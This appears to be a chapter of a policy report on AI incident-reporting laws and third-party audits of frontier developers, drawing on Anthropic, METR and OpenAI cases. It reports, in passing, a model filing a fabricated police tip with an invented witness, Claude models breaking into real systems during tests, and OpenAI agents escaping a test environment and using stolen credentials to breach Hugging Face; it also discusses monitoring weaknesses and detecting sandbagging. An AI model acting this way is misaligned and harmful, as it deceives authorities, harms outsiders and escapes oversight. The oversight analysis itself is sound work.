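Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful age discrimination by the clerk's screening tool could count as such a breach. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

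American states have aimed their rules at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a set computing threshold.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | In practice, once the rules for high-risk systems do |
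| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | From 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so it doesn't have to complete its review before telling anyone. The provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

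All three deadlines in the table start when the company learns of the incident. If they had applied to the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's 72 days without noticing would not have counted, and its nine further days would have met the 15-day limits. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. It would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting something it could not have known about, but a law could require every report to give the dates of the incident and its discovery, so that regulators could see which companies are slow to notice.

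California's law almost certainly did not require the company to report the tip. It covers events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in Philadelphia, and investigators never saw the tip. A high threshold keeps regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but it lets companies decide whether to report near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same mistake may cause a crash next time. Similarly, had the false tip reached a detective, it could have led them to an innocent person.

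Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary in that sense, and the company deserves some credit for it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology leaders had signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", ABC News reported. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents then pushed the government towards compulsory reporting.

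### The costs of keeping and searching logs

An agent's full log can contain applicants' health problems, customers' bank details and everything an employee typed to the agent. Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users. They recommend storing facts about an exchange instead of its text where possible, and recording who looks at the log. Their program stores hashes of each request and reply, with an optional short preview.

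Storing only hashes of an agent's actions protects privacy but loses evidence. With only hashes, Anthropic would know that its model had submitted something to a police website, but not that the model had invented a witness. The police could supply the text, and a matching hash would confirm that the model had sent it, but only if someone first suspected the tip. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of actions that affect outsiders, such as forms, emails and payments, under tight access controls, and to keep only hashes of the rest.

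Even with the full text of the logs, someone has to find the few entries that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This review found no other case as severe.

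Reviewing each of those 9.2 million transcripts for one minute would take a person about 77 working years, so some automation is unavoidable. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and it could share whatever blind spot had caused the problem. People could estimate how many incidents Claude misses by checking a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. The search that Anthropic described on 9 September also did not find the July tip, which Anthropic discovered 19 days later.

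The most serious weakness is that the party under suspicion usually holds the records. Anthropic decided which transcripts to search, what counted as an incident, how severe each one was and how much to publish. Nothing suggests that it hid anything, and it published embarrassing facts about itself. A less candid company could have left the tip in the spam folder, and nobody outside the company would have known. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", Bot Mutiny reported.

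An outsider's request for records has already helped once. Anthropic noticed the transcripts missing from its first search in August, while assembling material to share with the outside evaluator METR.

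## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

METR also reviews Anthropic's own argument that its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, but from January 2028 Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to have a yearly third-party audit. METR's reviews give a good idea of what such an audit could find and what could hinder it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

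Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July, including Mythos 5. A long section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The right-hand column suggests what an outsider would want to see before accepting each claim.

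| Anthropic's claim | What would help an outsider check it |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Tests that would expose a model performing badly on purpose |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Every known incident, not a selection |
| Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Details of the training process, and transcripts |
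| Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Tests that the model cannot tell from real use |
| Safeguards would probably limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | How often monitoring catches planted misbehaviour |
| Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit harm from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment | The same test, with a model trying to avoid detection |
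| Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat | A list of threats that someone else drew up |
| The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low | Records of who can alter the training |

Anthropic is noticeably less sure of its safeguards against a thoroughly misaligned model than of its other defences. Its case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist, which is one of the hardest claims to test.

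*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment by three METR researchers, who read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

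METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have been too optimistic.

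METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because reassurance based on limited capabilities quickly becomes outdated. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model is no better aligned or safeguarded but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after METR published its review.

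### Seeing more and publishing less

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

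METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. If the review had covered only whether the conclusion was right, readers would not have learned this, and Anthropic would have had no reason to improve the survey.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

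Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and it did so extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

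An account of which methods speed up AI research could help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, which is a better reason for redacting it than ordinary commercial secrecy. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much text Anthropic cut for each purpose. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

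That judgement was difficult because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A second team with the same material might have reached a different view. A regulator could arrange a second review without publishing anything, by giving the unredacted report to another evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality.

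METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous risk report, which can be sensible because a company learns more about what to measure. But nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide whether its models had crossed it.

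### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what the documents leave out. At OpenAI, three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute about such contact between employees and evaluators.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

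OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust but did not publicly say what the researchers had done or what information was involved.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him because of the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

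EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a later report by The Wall Street Journal. According to that report, OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

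The public evidence does not settle who was right. A company can legitimately object to employees discussing its secrets in self-deleting messages, which are also a poor way to run an inquiry that may later need a record. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee whose job was to brief the evaluator lost that job over how he did it, and colleagues will probably be more cautious with the next evaluator. The three researchers feared this effect, which can occur even if OpenAI did not intend it.

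A contract with an evaluator could fairly easily name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, give them an approved, recorded channel, and forbid punishing them for honest answers. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Those contracts should also cover what happens after a review. In a separate three-week pilot that summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities in the version they examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim. An auditor who returns every year can check whether the problems found the year before were fixed.

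### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require Anthropic or OpenAI to hire an auditor. The law, which has applied since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

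Each of these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company:

- decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces that risk, and checks that the measures are adequate before release
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- handles serious incidents
- manages the risk from models that it uses internally.

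The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and states to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following the framework, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

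SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so employees have clearer protection when they report to a government than when they answer questions from an evaluator their employer has invited.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

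New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. It puts a state office in charge of overseeing them and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Start | Yearly outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
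| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws are about disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The payroll clerk's rejection falls far below that threshold, even if the model that ranked her came from a frontier developer.

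### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires audits only of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small laboratories the expense. It could also exempt a well-funded start-up with little revenue, although its model might be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

The requirement closes a gap in the other two laws. A regulator in California can punish a false statement about a safety framework, but it first needs a reason to suspect one. A yearly audit takes place even if there has been no complaint or leak.

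AI developers can release several model versions between annual audits. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for new versions of Fable and Mythos in June, September and November 2026. An audit every January would have covered all three at once, months after customers had started using the first. The auditor could still tell whether the company had followed its rules for each release, but too late to delay any of them. An extra, shorter check before each major release would fix this, but it would slow the company down.

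An audit's worth depends on how much the auditor can see. An auditor who received only a polished report could criticise its argument but not examine the underlying records, as was the case for METR in October. To confirm that a company ran a test before release, the auditor needs the dated results, the version of the model and the approval. To find out whether anyone ignored a warning, the auditor also needs to question staff without their managers present.

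Independence is harder to secure if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Because the audit is compulsory, Illinois could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is 0.006%, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $1.5 billion. A developer could rationally prefer the $3 million fine to a month's delay. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits may worry it more, but these depend on how much of the audit the public can read.

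### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can examine whether a company followed its safety framework and, as a separate question, whether the framework was adequate.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above 80. A new model scores 78, and the company releases it. An auditor checking compliance would look at the date of the test, repeat some of the scoring, confirm that the right person had approved the release, and pass the company. An auditor judging adequacy would ask why the limit was 80 and not 60, and whether the test measured anything that would help a terrorist make such a weapon.

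A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can get a perfect result while a stricter competitor fails because of a missing signature. If audits are public and companies choose what their frameworks contain, the easiest way for a company to improve next year's result is to commit to less.

Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, has already criticised Anthropic for this kind of retreat. He objected that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that it had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

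Amodei has a point, because a threshold written in 2024 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and a company that could never revise its promises would make very vague ones. But a framework that a company can rewrite is a weak standard for auditing that company. Without deciding how much risk is acceptable, the auditor could at least list every change since the previous audit, state whether the company would have failed under the old wording, and report any promise too vague to test.

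Competent people will disagree about whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. METR's reviews are mostly judgements of this kind. They are more useful to the public than a checklist, but a developer could fairly object to a fine based on METR's best guess. It would be sensible to punish broken promises and false statements, and to publish judgements about adequacy without a penalty. If several reviewers found the same weakness, legislators could write a minimum standard.

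### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which deals with independent verification organisations (private bodies that assess AI against safety standards), and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

Under SB 813 as first proposed in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would submit its own plan for judging and reducing risk. Developers could volunteer for certification, and those certified would in return have a defence if sued over injury or property damage.

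Supporters of this model argue that private experts can update a standard much faster than a legislature can, and that legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer. Both arguments are plausible. European standards for high-risk AI were so late that the EU postponed its law, and companies seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates even though they have very little legal value.

The 2025 proposal was risky because the same body would have written the standard and sold the certificate. Verification bodies could have competed for customers by offering easier plans, and only the attorney general could have stopped them. A developer would then have chosen its standard as well as its verifier. In the EU, a notified body cannot lower the legal requirements to make a product pass.

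The strength of the legal protection that verification gives developers also matters. If verification counts only as evidence of care, an injured person can answer with evidence of carelessness. If it creates a presumption of care, the injured person has to disprove it, usually with records that the developer holds. If it is a complete defence, a victim could lose even after proving that the certifier had missed something obvious. The women who received PIP's breast implants could pursue both the manufacturer and the certifier. A complete defence would rule out claims against a verified developer, so it would be fair only if victims could sue the verifier and the verifier could afford to pay.

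AB 1405, a more modest bill, required auditors to enrol with California's Government Operations Agency in the version that the state Assembly passed in 2025. Members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. New York City has no register of the auditors who test hiring software, so employers there have to judge an auditor's competence for themselves.

A registry makes it easier to find auditors and to complain about them, but enrolment does not prove skill, and buyers could easily mistake it for the state's approval. Even with a registry, frontier developers can go unaudited, because SB 53 does not require audits.

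### Federal proposals

Congress has considered both voluntary and compulsory approaches to outside checking. In 2024 Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act, which would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for people who evaluate AI systems. Companies would not have had to hire an evaluator, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced AI in a programme run by the Department of Energy. Government examiners would replace private auditors and have less need to please the companies they test, but the government would have to compete with those companies for staff.

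The more immediate question for Illinois is whether a federal law will override state laws. A draft bill leaked in autumn 2026 after Anthropic had shared it with Congress. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin said it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the episode better. The draft was still a proposal at the end of October.

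Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, since writing the same report in three formats does not improve safety. But only the states currently have compulsory rules of this kind in the United States. A federal law that replaced them without requiring audits itself could cancel Illinois's first audits before they take place.

### The comparison with accountants

People who favour AI audits often compare them to audits of company accounts, which outsiders have checked for more than a century. Amodei prefers to compare them to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees.

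Comparing METR to a bank supervisor overstates METR's power, because a bank supervisor works for the government and a bank cannot ask it to leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, because an evaluator whose access is not protected by law or contract knows that a harsh report could end that access.

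On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not remove the conflict. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, but nobody can know whether an auditor without them would have been more critical.

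Legal rules helped make American auditors independent of their clients. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to those companies, and made a committee of the client's directors, not its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. Illinois could adopt most of these rules for AI auditors without waiting for AI science to improve.

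Copying the standards of financial auditing would be harder. Two accountants who examine the same invoice can usually agree whether the company recorded it correctly. Nobody has an equivalent rule for deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk even if it existed. An AI auditor can therefore be confident that a company ran its tests without being confident that the tests work. A report with only a "passed" result would hide this difference, so auditors should state the two findings separately.

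The risk of being sued by investors who relied on a bad audit also gives accountants a reason to be careful. Investors can at least calculate their losses, but the damage from a danger missed in a frontier model could far exceed what any evaluator could pay. A small non-profit would probably refuse the work if it faced unlimited liability. Capping damages, requiring insurance and banning evaluators for serious negligence would be more realistic.

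Outside evaluators can cause harm as well as overlook it. Anthropic found that one outside partner had built all four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Regardless of who made that error, contracts for such testing should specify in advance who checks the models' internet access and who pays if it is misconfigured.

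The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve. An auditor needs to understand how developers train and monitor advanced models, and most people who do have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or know many people who have. METR has investigated both Anthropic and OpenAI within a few months. This lets it compare the companies, but each must trust it with secrets that the other would want to see. Long bans on moving between developers and auditors would make auditors more independent, but would further reduce the number of qualified people available.

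Financial auditing has a milder version of the same problem, because four firms audit most large companies. Together those firms employ well over a million people, while Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives access to six people.
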